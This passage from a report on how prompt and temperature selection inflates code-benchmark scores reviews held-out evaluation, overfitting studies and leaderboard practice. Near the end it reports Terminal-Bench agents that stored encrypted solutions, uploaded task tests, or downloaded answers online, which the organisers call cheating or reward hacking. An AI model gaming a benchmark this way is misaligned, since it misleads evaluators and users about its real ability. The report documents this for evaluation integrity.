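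The mix sometimes did worse than the best single temperature on left-out problems. With 512 attempts, the best mix for Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.9% on the problems used to choose it, compared with 84.6% for the best single temperature. On left-out problems, the mix fell to 83.7%, while the single temperature stayed at 84.6%. Only 85 problems were available for this model, and a mix has more ways to fit their peculiarities than a single temperature does.

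Spreading the attempts equally across temperatures, as Wu and colleagues did, also scored lower than using one tuned temperature. But this comparison is somewhat unfair to their method, because Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2, while Orly and colleagues went up to 2.0 for Mistral and 4.2 for Qwen3-8B. The models almost always fail at those temperatures, so an equal mix over a narrower range would probably do better.

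Chen and colleagues had found that Codex did best at a higher temperature with 100 attempts than with one. *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks* (Hassan, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in scripts for Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The leading models in the study did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.6 to 0.8 with ten.

### Why mixing temperatures adds so little

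Orly and colleagues explain why a mix of temperatures doesn't do much better than a single temperature, even if problems have different best temperatures.

Suppose a user has 100 attempts at one of two problems but doesn't know which one it is. The model solves each problem 2% of the time at that problem's best temperature, and almost never at the other's. At a temperature in between, it solves either problem 1.2% of the time.

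- Dividing the attempts equally between the two best temperatures gives 50 useful attempts at 2%, and the model succeeds 64% of the time.
- Using the compromise temperature throughout gives 100 attempts at 1.2%, and the model succeeds 70% of the time.

If one problem's best temperature never worked on another problem, dividing the attempts would waste half of them, so it would be worthwhile only if the success rate at the compromise temperature were less than about half the peak. At a success rate of 0.8% per attempt, for example, the compromise would succeed only 55% of the time. In practice, one problem's best temperature usually has some success on another problem, so dividing the attempts wastes less than half. When Orly and colleagues model the success rates as bell-shaped curves, the success rate at the compromise temperature has to reach about 61% of the peak for the compromise to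 be the better choice.

The number of attempts also determines which problems matter. Suppose a user with 100 attempts finds a temperature that doubles the success rate on a problem:

| Success rate per attempt | Solved within 100 attempts before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The better temperature makes a large difference only when the success rate is near 1 in 100. More generally, with K attempts, the choice of temperature matters most for problems with success rates near 1/K. Orly and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of these problems varies by about a factor of 20. Problems of similar difficulty tend to share efficient temperatures, so one temperature can work well for most of them. The best single temperature changes with the number of attempts because the choice then matters most for problems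 of a different difficulty.

The problems used for tuning therefore need not closely match the difficulty of those a user will face. Orly and colleagues tested this by randomly changing the weight given to each problem when they chose the temperature. Even when the weights were heavily distorted, about 90% of the choices for Mistral on LiveCodeBench lost less than 10% of the original score. The choice was less stable with only four attempts, and 70% of choices stayed within that limit under the most extreme distortions.

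These results apply to users who fix their temperatures before seeing the problem. In the example with two problems, a perfect selector would run all 100 attempts at each problem's best temperature and succeed 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the compromise. Mixing temperatures can therefore add almost nothing even when knowing the best temperature for each problem would help a lot.

If a shared temperature is within a problem's efficient range, it achieves at least half of the problem's peak success rate, so switching to the problem's best temperature helps no more than about doubling the number of attempts. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, doubling the attempts from 64 to 128 at the best single temperature raised the score by 8.6 points. Using each problem's best temperature could help more on hard problems whose efficient range excludes the shared temperature.

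### Choosing a temperature without test results

A selector has to choose a temperature without using the test results. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) use the language model's uncertainty about its next token, measured by entropy. As the temperature rises, entropy increases slowly at first, then sharply as the text breaks down. They explain the jump with a simple model in which each unsuitable token makes further unsuitable tokens more likely.

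Their method, TURN, finds the temperature at which this breakdown begins. It generates samples at temperatures 0.1 apart and takes the logarithm of the average entropy at each. It then picks the temperature where the curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. If only one sample has to be correct, as in pass@k, it adds 0.1 to that temperature.

Du and colleagues tested TURN with 13 models on 100 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, with 128 attempts per problem. On average, TURN scored 0.59 points below the best temperature found by trying several for each model. This probably slightly overstates the shortfall, because the best temperature was chosen and scored on the same problems. TURN scored 0.4 points above a fixed temperature of 0.9, the best single choice for all the models. Without the added 0.1, it would have scored slightly below the fixed 0.9. A badly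 chosen fixed temperature did much worse, with a temperature of 0.1 losing 22.5 points.

TURN chooses one temperature for each combination of model and task type, not for each problem. It can therefore recover part of the tuning gap but none of the selector gap.

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, consider what an ideal method would do at each token. They look for the sampling rule that maximises pass@k while keeping the output varied and plausible, and prove that it gives each possible next token a probability proportional to

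(p × exp(ηV))^(1/T)

Here p is the model's probability for the token, T is the temperature, and V measures how promising the program would be if it continued with that token, including its chance of passing the tests. The number η sets how much weight V gets, and if η is 0, the rule is close to ordinary temperature sampling. A user doesn't know V, so a practical method has to estimate it or do without it.

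Papagiannis and colleagues compared a tuned fixed temperature with three alternatives. CTD chooses one temperature that gives a target amount of randomness. AdapT, an earlier method, adapts the temperature during generation. TMAD-Gated uses a predictor trained on other problems to estimate which continuations will pass, and looks a few tokens ahead when the model is uncertain. These are the pass@5 scores on 64 problems kept out of training:

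| Model | Benchmark | Fixed | CTD | AdapT | TMAD-Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval | 46.2% | 45.1% | 46.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | MBPP | 36.7% | 38.2% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | HumanEval | 54.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | MBPP | 61.6% | 59.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval | 23.3% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 25.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | MBPP | 26.0% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 30.3% |

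On average, CTD scored about 1 point below the fixed temperature and AdapT about 1 point above it. HumanEval scores varied by several points between runs, so none of the gains on that benchmark is clear. TMAD-Gated gained more on MBPP, including 17.8 points with the smallest model. But it also favours tokens that are predicted to lead to a passing program, so we can't attribute the whole gain to temperature. Because it looks ahead, generating five programs with TMAD-Gated also takes more computation than generating five with ordinary sampling.

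Another approach is to spread the attempts over several temperatures and then generate tests to choose between the results. *CodeChemist* (2025) does this for programming languages in which models are weaker. The system generates ten solutions in a language that the model handles well and uses their most common outputs as the expected answers for its tests. In the target language, it generates one program at temperature 0 and three each at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. In most cases, this mix did better than ten programs at a single temperature. The user doesn't need to supply tests or know which temperature suits the problem.

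To reduce the computation their mix of temperatures needed, Wu and colleagues dropped temperatures 0.1 to 0.3 after finding that higher temperatures also solved the problems these could solve. They also stopped sampling early on problems where the answers agreed within and across temperatures. On LiveCodeBench, the two changes cut computation by 26% to 35% without lowering any model's score. Dropping three of the twelve non-zero temperatures accounts for 25 percentage points of that saving, so stopping early added between 1 and 10.

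None of these comparisons includes the score from using the best temperature for each problem, so they don't show how much of the selector gap a method closes. They also keep the prompt wording fixed when comparing temperatures. In the Codex grid, however, choosing the wording for each problem at temperature 0 added more than choosing the temperature. Hassan and colleagues did vary the prompt, testing three levels of detail. More detail often helped the stronger models when they had ten attempts, but it sometimes led to needlessly complicated scripts, and no level was best for every model.

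## Experiments that score the chosen prompt on fresh problems

An evaluator can measure the winner's curse directly by choosing a prompt on one set of problems and scoring it on another. If the two sets are equally hard, the drop in score shows how much the first score was overstated. In the experiments below, the drop ranges from under one point with large question sets to almost 20 points with 16 questions. Most of these experiments concern tasks other than programming, and in all of them the researchers chose one prompt or temperature for a whole benchmark.

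### Eleven models on maths and law questions

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on the Math and Law sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that does not test coding. They produced candidate prompts with random search and with DSPy, a framework that optimises prompts automatically. Each search used between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. They then scored a shortlist of prompts on questions the search had not used.

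The table compares three ways to report the winning prompt's score. Each figure is the average difference from the team's reference score, in percentage points.

| Questions and search method | Choose and score on all questions | Choose on half, score on the other half | Average of ten such splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 |
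| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 |

Scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to select it therefore gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference. The reference comes from a soft selection rule, which picks a prompt at random but slightly favours those with higher scores. A prompt that scores 40% is only 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the shortlist and does not measure the winner's success rate on new questions. The gap includes the real advantage of the best prompt over a typical one.

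The soft reference differs from both standards that Berman and colleagues discuss, the true value of the selected option and the true value of the best one. Subtracting the last column of the table from the first removes the reference and leaves 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is how much higher the winner scored on the questions used to choose it than on the others. Part of this difference arises because choosing with only half the questions is less reliable, so the winner's curse here was probably less than one point.

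In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with the target for its own selection rule, and the winner's reported score is then only 0.22 points too high. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats the prompts' measured scores as their true success rates. It includes the loss from sometimes choosing a worse prompt, but not the effect of luck on the measured scores.

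The choice of reference also affects the paper's claim that reporting the winner can change which system a company would deploy. When Zhang and colleagues judged both methods against the soft reference, the winner's score was right in 109 of 176 cases about whether tuning had beaten the default, and their own method was right in 167. When they judged each method against its own target, both were right in 165 cases.

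### The protocol and a single held-out split

Their method, SIREN, has six steps:

1. Run the prompt search, keep a shortlist and make no further changes to it.
2. Run every prompt on the shortlist on a separate pool of questions.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Use the scores on the first half to give each prompt a weight.
4. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average.
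5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different splits and average the results.
6. Randomly reweight the questions 2,000 times to calculate a confidence interval.

The weights come from applying the softmax formula, which turns token scores into probabilities, to the prompts' success rates at a temperature of 1. The confidence interval allows for the effect a question can have on both the weights and the scores on the second half.

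A simpler method is a single held-out split, in which the evaluator chooses the winning prompt on one half of the questions and reports its score on the other. That score is right on average for the chosen prompt, but it depends heavily on which questions land in which half. In a programming test that Zhang and colleagues also ran, the single split averaged only 0.12 points above the reference, but the average size of its error was 4.25 points. Averaging ten splits, each with one winner, reduced the average error size to 1.91 points, and SIREN reduced it to 1.39. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeating the split, not from SIREN's soft weights.

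Soft weights make confidence intervals more reliable. When two prompts are nearly tied, a few questions can change which one wins, and the usual formulas don't handle such jumps well. In a simulation, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, but at least 93.7% of the time with soft weights. A programmer who will install one prompt still needs to know how the winner performs, and the average over ten splits measures that more directly.

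Both methods split the questions after the search has finished, so neither measures how well another run of the search would do. Measuring that requires rerunning the search, which Zhang and colleagues did for one model on the Law questions. They set aside a fifth of the questions, ran the whole search on part of the rest, and tested the prompt it returned on that fifth. They did this for each fifth in turn, with four searches each time. The resulting prompts scored 32.4% on average, the soft rule scored 32.0%, and SIREN's estimate was 32.7%.

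### A programming test with 18 temperatures

For the programming test, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on HumanEval+ Mini, a version of HumanEval with additional tests. They generated two programs per problem at each of 18 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.8. They used 100 problems to narrow these to ten temperatures, then used the other 64 both to choose the best temperature and to score it. They repeated this with 164 different divisions of the problems.

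The winning temperature scored 2.6 to 2.7 points above the soft reference on the problems used to choose it. On problems not used to choose it, the winner scored 0.4 to 0.5 points below the reference, averaged over ten splits, a drop of about 3.1 points.

This is about four times the gap in the MMLU-Pro results. When an evaluator makes one choice for a whole benchmark, the overstatement should shrink with the square root of the number of problems. The Law section has 1,101 questions, 17 times as many as the 64 programming problems, so the programming gap should be about four times as large. The models and options also differed, so the close agreement is partly a coincidence, but the size of the problem set probably matters more than whether the task is programming.

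Orly and colleagues' leave-one-out test, also on programming problems, showed a loss of at most 1.2 points.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

An evaluator who rewords a prompt after each failure is searching for a better prompt without a fixed list of options. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies an automated version of this search. A language model receives its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a small selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. It runs for up to 20 rounds, using the same selection set each time.

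Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items. In their main study, they fixed the design and hypotheses before the first run and ran each loop eight times. They drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the loop's measurements without adding examples to learn from.

The tasks were TREC (classifying questions by the type of answer needed), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) and GSM8K (solving school maths problems). The table shows how many percentage points the final score on the selection set was above accuracy on the held-out items.

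| Model and task | 16 selection items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

Under the square-root rule, 16 times as many items would make the excess four times smaller. The excess shrank by a factor of four or five on Banking77 and GSM8K and by a factor of more than 12 on TREC. The rule assumes that the options stay equally close, but on TREC some rewrites were much better than others, which probably reduced the bias further.

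The score on the selection set can be greatly overstated whether or not the model really improved. With 16 items, the smaller model improved by 13.7 points on the held-out TREC items. On Banking77, its score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while its held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, so the apparent improvement was due to chance.

Reusing the same items made the problem worse. With 16 items, the excess over the starting instruction's own error averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. More than half of the later excess was therefore already present early on, when the loop had made only a few choices.

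A newer model and a published prompt optimiser gave similar results. When Hu and Tang started Qwen3.5-4B from an instruction that already worked well, the loop overstated its gains by 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77 with 16 items, but by about 1.5 points on each with 256. They also ran GEPA, which rewrites prompts after analysing failures. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but its held-out scores rose by 19.2 and 1.2. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on their published gains.

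Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias. For loops with 16 selection items, the typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so a held-out score can be too noisy to show whether a prompt is better.

Holding out data also did not improve the choices. Hu and Tang split the selection set in half, chose the best rewrite on one half, and adopted it only if it also won on the other. With 16 items, the loops that did this finished an average of 1.6 points below the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Each half had only eight items, so each choice was based on less information.

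Hu and Tang did not test programming tasks. Their loops also generated answers deterministically, apart from small variations between runs. They expect random output to add measurement noise and increase the winner's curse, if the prompts differ as much as before.

### Why image classifiers overfitted so little

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for years without the inflated scores that these results might suggest. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, has a test set of 50,000 images. Researchers have published hundreds of results on it and probably evaluated thousands of other models on it during development.

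In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. A large winner's curse could produce drops like these.

But the models kept almost the same ranking, and models that scored higher on the old test lost less on the new one. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If later models had gained their advantage by fitting the old images, much of that advantage should have disappeared on the new ones. The best ImageNet model on the old test lost 10.7 points, while a method from before modern neural networks lost 11.0. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) makes the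 same point about models that predate ImageNet, which nobody could have tuned on its test set.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had asked online workers which images showed a given object, and built several test sets from the answers. All the images were correctly labelled and came from the same source. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the images that workers selected most often, but 11.8 points lower for images chosen to match how often workers selected the original ones.

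A drop in a tuned prompt's score on fresh problems is weak evidence of a winner's curse unless the evaluator also runs the default setting on those problems. If the tuned prompt falls from 60% to 50% and the default falls from 40% to 30%, the new problems are probably harder and the 20-point advantage is real.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out that test-set reuse had inflated every model's score by a similar amount. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores at the end. The two parts should be equally hard, so a higher public score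 would suggest overfitting.

In most competitions the two scores were close, even with up to 35,000 submissions. The best submissions' scores were typically overstated by less than one point. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, with 90 to 209 examples in one part, or splits that were not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples.

Large test sets explain much of this. If 10,000 equally accurate models had independent errors on 50,000 images, the best model's measured accuracy would exceed its true accuracy by less than one percentage point. Real models also make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models agree with each other more than their accuracy would predict, and proved that this similarity reduces overfitting. Shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse for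 the same reason.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) warns that an analyst who uses each result to design the next model can, in principle, overfit substantially with relatively few evaluations.

Suppose an analyst submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and sees only the total score of each set. The best set will score about 51.6%, which is only slightly misleading. But if the analyst reverses every set that scored below 50% and then answers each question by majority vote across the 1,000 sets, the result will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other. The score on this test rises because the total scores contain some information about the individual answers.

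Researchers trying to build better image classifiers have little reason to do this. Recht and colleagues suggest that these researchers may also unintentionally limit what they learn from the test set, much as some leaderboard rules are designed to do.

### Why the reassurance does not cover per-problem choices

An evaluator who picks a setting for each problem can see which setting passed on which problem, so she doesn't need to infer anything from total scores. In the yes-or-no test, she could score 75% by taking two sets of random answers and using whichever was right on each question. With ten sets, she would score 99.9%.

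A larger test set doesn't reduce the bias from choosing a setting for each problem. An evaluator who chooses one setting for all of HumanEval still has only 164 problems, which is closer to the Kaggle exceptions than to the recommended 10,000.

Similarity between the options still helps, as it did with the 19 Codex prompts at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, however, a program can pass by luck even when every prompt is the same. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they ran five prompts ten times each on Law questions at temperature 1. For 11.6% of the prompt-question pairs, some answers were right and others wrong.

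### A worked report on eight problems

An evaluator needs separate problems for choosing a prompt and for scoring it, even though a prompt has no parameters to train. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that, although the model learns nothing from the evaluation, the evaluator learns from it when she uses the scores to decide which prompt to report.

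In this invented example, she has a default setting and two alternatives, A and B. She puts eight problems in random order and generates ten programs per problem at each setting. The first number in each cell is how many of the first five programs passed, and the second is how many of the last five did.

| Problem | Default | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
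| 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 0 |
| 6 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |
| 7 | 2, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 8 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 2 |

She uses problems 1 to 4 to choose the best single setting. The default passes 12 times out of 40, A passes 24 times and B passes 16 times, so she chooses A. On problems 5 to 8, A passes 20 times out of 40 and the default passes 12 times.

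For the per-problem best, she uses only the first five programs for each problem to choose, picking A for problems 5 and 7 and B for problems 6 and 8. With these choices, 15 of 20 programs passed among the first five for each problem, but only 11 of 20 passed among the last five.

| Score | On the data used to choose | On held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No choice made | 30% |
| Best single setting | 60% | 50% |
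| Best setting for each problem | 75% | 55% |

All the held-out scores come from problems 5 to 8. The default also scores 30% and A also scores 50% on the last five programs alone, so the three figures are comparable. If she had used all the data both to choose and to score, she would have reported a per-problem best of 62.5%.

The held-out figures apply to different users. A new user who switches to A can expect about 50%. The 55% applies only to someone who has already run and tested 15 programs on the same problem. To offer users more than 50%, the evaluator would need a selector, which she could write using problems 1 to 4 and test on problems 5 to 8. At temperature 0, only that test would be informative.

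Four problems are far too few for a real comparison, because the difference between 50% and 55% is a single program out of 20. With a full benchmark, she should repeat the procedure with many random splits and average the results, as Zhang and colleagues did. Averaging removes the luck of a single split, but the result still depends on which problems are in the benchmark.

Her report could then say, "We tried three settings and generated 30 programs per problem. On held-out data, the default scored 30%, the best single setting 50%, and the best setting for each problem 55%." Stating the number of programs lets readers consider other ways to use them. In this example, at least one of the ten programs generated for each problem with the default setting passed, so a user with tests could have solved all eight problems without changing the setting.

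## What developers, papers and leaderboards report

Few published success rates come with held-out scores like those in the eight-problem example. But developers and leaderboard organisers usually choose one setting for a whole benchmark, which keeps the winner's curse small, and they usually say how they chose it. In 2021 evaluators mainly chose the temperature, but they now choose the software that runs the model and the time it has to finish, which can change a score by 20 points.

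### One temperature for each number of attempts

Chen and colleagues tried several temperatures for Codex on HumanEval and reported the best one for each k. To compare models of different sizes, they used the best values for one mid-sized model, 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They repeated the search for the version of Codex with extra training and used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100.

Luck can add very little to a score chosen this way. With 200 programs for each of 164 problems, pass@1 at one temperature is based on 32,800 programs and has a standard deviation of at most 0.28 points. The best score from ten equally good temperatures would be less than half a point too high. If the team had chosen among ten temperatures separately for each problem, the average score could have been more than 5 points too high, because each temperature would have been judged on only 200 programs per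 problem.

The gain belongs to the tuning gap, because a programmer knows how many programs she is willing to check before she sees a problem.

Chen and colleagues also tuned the temperature for rival models, taking the best of three settings for GPT-Neo and the best of two for GPT-J, both open models from other developers. Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1 and GPT-J scored 11.6%, a difference far too large to come from the choice of temperature.

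On APPS, a larger set of contest-style problems, the team used a temperature of 0.6 for every k and warned that a lower one could improve pass@1. For a second score, which does involve a separate choice for each problem, they generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the three examples in the task description, and scored the rest. This raised Codex's pass@1 on the introductory problems from 4.1% to 22.8%. A user could do the same, because the examples come with the problem. The paper labels the two scores "raw" and "filtered", so readers can see that the higher one required many more programs.

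### How later reports chose their settings

The best temperature varies between models, even for the same k. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and recommended tuning the temperature for each model and use.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) tested models on HumanEval with many additional tests. For most models, it reported the best pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 and the temperature that produced each. To save time and money, the team ran GPT-4 only at temperature 0, and ChatGPT only at 0 and 0.8. Choosing among several sampling temperatures could therefore slightly raise the reported scores of most models, but not those of GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

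Reporting every result avoids having to choose which one to report. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) gives scores at seven temperatures. At the lowest, one of its models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, solved 45.7% of HumanEval with either one attempt or five. With five attempts, its score rose to 59.6% at the best temperature and fell to 13.7% at the highest. Because the paper also reports a score of 56.6% at the neighbouring temperature, readers can see that the high score does not depend on a single temperature setting.

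Another option is to take the setting from earlier research, as Zhang and Kothari did for temperature and top-p. They used one prompt format for all six of their models. Choosing a setting did not inflate their scores, but a temperature that worked well in earlier studies may suit some of the models better than others.

Benchmark organisers can also fix the setting. SWE-bench has a "bash-only" leaderboard that runs every model in the same minimal software, mini-SWE-agent, which the organisers say they do not tune for higher scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a similarly simple loop, with a prompt that includes an instruction to every model not to modify the tests. Without this instruction, a model might rename a method as part of a sensible fix and then fail the original tests. The instruction raises scores for a reason specific to the benchmark, but its wording is the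 same for every problem.

Developers who test their own models make more choices. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that a model carries out through a command line. Anthropic ran most models in Terminus-2, a basic program from Terminal-Bench's developers, but ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own software. It allowed up to three times the standard computing resources.

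| Report | Setting | Attempts per problem | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, HumanEval | Best temperature for each k, top-p 0.95 | 200 | Results, once for each k |
| *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* | Best temperature for each k; only 0 for GPT-4, and 0 and 0.8 for ChatGPT | Scores for 1, 10 and 100; one for GPT-4 | Results, once for each model and k, except for GPT-4 and ChatGPT |
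| *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* | Seven temperatures | Scores for 1 and 5 | None, as all appear |
| Zhang and Kothari | Temperature 0.1, top-p 0.95, one prompt format | 1 in each language | Earlier studies |
| SWE-bench, bash-only | mini-SWE-agent, same configuration for all models | 1 scored result | Organisers' rule |
| Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, as Buchanan and colleagues describe it | Terminus-2, up to three times the standard resources | 5 to 15 | Developer's decision |

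None of these six reports presents a per-problem best as an ordinary success rate. They are too few to rule out the practice elsewhere, but they show that the usual choice is one setting for each model, or for each model and number of attempts. Döderlein and colleagues did publish a per-problem best, the 79.27% for Codex, and they describe it in the body of the paper as a retrospective look at each problem.

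### Agent software and time limits

Several leading models no longer let users choose the temperature, and benchmark organisers have had to adapt. SWE-bench used to set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, but has left it unset since version 2 of mini-SWE-agent. Models that used to run at temperature 0 may now give different results from run to run, so the score from a single run may depend more on luck than before.

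Models now usually work as agents, using software that lets them run commands, read the output and try again. The evaluator still chooses this software, as well as the reasoning effort, time limit, memory and number of attempts.

Buchanan and colleagues measured how agent software and time limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. At the standard time limits, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2. (Codex CLI is OpenAI's agent software, not the 2021 Codex model.) When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex CLI therefore seems to help these models mainly by making them faster, not by letting them solve tasks they otherwise couldn't.

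More than half of failed attempts at the standard limits ran out of time. The share was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, but these programs ran different models, so the software may not be the only cause of the difference.

Entries on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 show differences of a similar size. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% with the Terminus-2 agent and 78.4% with SageAgent, while GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6% across agents. Each entry makes five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, so random variation in generation gives a score a standard deviation of about 2 points at most, and it does not explain gaps this large on its own. But this is not a controlled experiment, because different teams built and submitted the agents, and the best agent for each model was selected from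 several entries.

The model still matters at least as much. In Terminus-2, the score rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 54.0% with GPT-5.2 and 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Buchanan and colleagues note that the developers of Terminal-Bench also found that the choice of model mattered more, on average, than the choice of agent software.

The computing environment can change a score too. According to a reference in the same paper, Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, reported a 5.5-point change for Claude Opus 4.5 after fixing only the tasks' environments. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks to make version 2.1, and individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 points. The tests for one task had required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this.

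Most of these choices belong to the tuning gap, since a user can install the better agent or wait longer for an answer. But scores from different sources are hard to compare. Official Terminal-Bench submissions are not allowed to change the time, processor, memory or storage limits, so Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 and a leaderboard entry may reflect different resources as well as different models.

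An evaluator could still recreate the per-problem best by picking the best agent for each task after seeing the results. This would be especially misleading on agent benchmarks because each task gets so few attempts. If five agents each had a 50% chance of solving a task and each made five attempts at it, the highest observed success rate would average about 75%.

The full SWE-bench leaderboard accepts systems that make several attempts and review them before submitting one answer. The share of issues such a system resolves is an honest figure if the system chooses its answer without seeing the hidden tests, since its users would get the same service. But the percentage alone doesn't show that the system did more work than one that makes a single attempt, which makes the two harder to compare.

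### Solutions hidden in the agent

Terminal-Bench has caught submissions that gave agents help with particular tasks. In its *leaderboard integrity update*, it describes three agents:

- OB-1, from a company called OpenBlock, stored encrypted solutions inside the program. The organisers removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests as part of its setup. QuantFlow said that this was an accident from adapting its internal testing code. The organisers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
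- ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The organisers changed the scores of those attempts to zero.

OpenBlock had already broken another rule by changing the default time limits, which the instructions in *submitting to leaderboard* require submissions to keep. Terminal-Bench (2025) found the change in a submission that seemed to qualify for first place. The organisers compared changing the limits to giving one student extra time in an exam. They believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith, and replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted.

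The organisers now count altering the benchmark to an agent's advantage, or giving the agent information about specific tasks, as cheating. They call it "reward hacking" when the agent itself exploits a loophole, such as finding a solution online. Submitters must provide a record of the agent's actions for every successful attempt, and an AI judge checks these records. Cheating leads to removal of the whole submission, while an attempt that involves reward hacking scores zero.

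Storing a solution is an extreme case of choosing a prompt for each problem, since the best possible prompt contains the answer. In a milder case, an agent would recognise each of the 89 tasks and load the wording that had worked best on it before. The rule appears to cover this too, because the agent would be using task-specific information even if none of the wordings contained a solution.

Only new tasks would lower either agent's score, and the same is true of a prompt chosen at temperature 0. Reading the records of the agent's actions can also expose the problem, and it doesn't require writing new tasks.

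The rule does not stop developers from repeatedly adjusting an agent's general instructions after seeing its results on the 89 public tasks. Even if no instruction mentions a task, the agent could gradually become better suited to this benchmark than to other work, as happened in the loops that Hu and Tang studied.

### Choosing the top of a leaderboard

Even if every entrant uses one setting and follows the rules, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess with a method called RULER, which they applied to a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries and 500 tasks. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and RULER lowered both scores to 78.3%.

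RULER uses a bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. It starts from a table of which systems solved which tasks, and works as follows:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N tasks in the benchmark, allowing repeats. With N = 500, Xu and colleagues use m = 268.
2. Rank all the systems on this draw and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all N tasks from its score on the draw.
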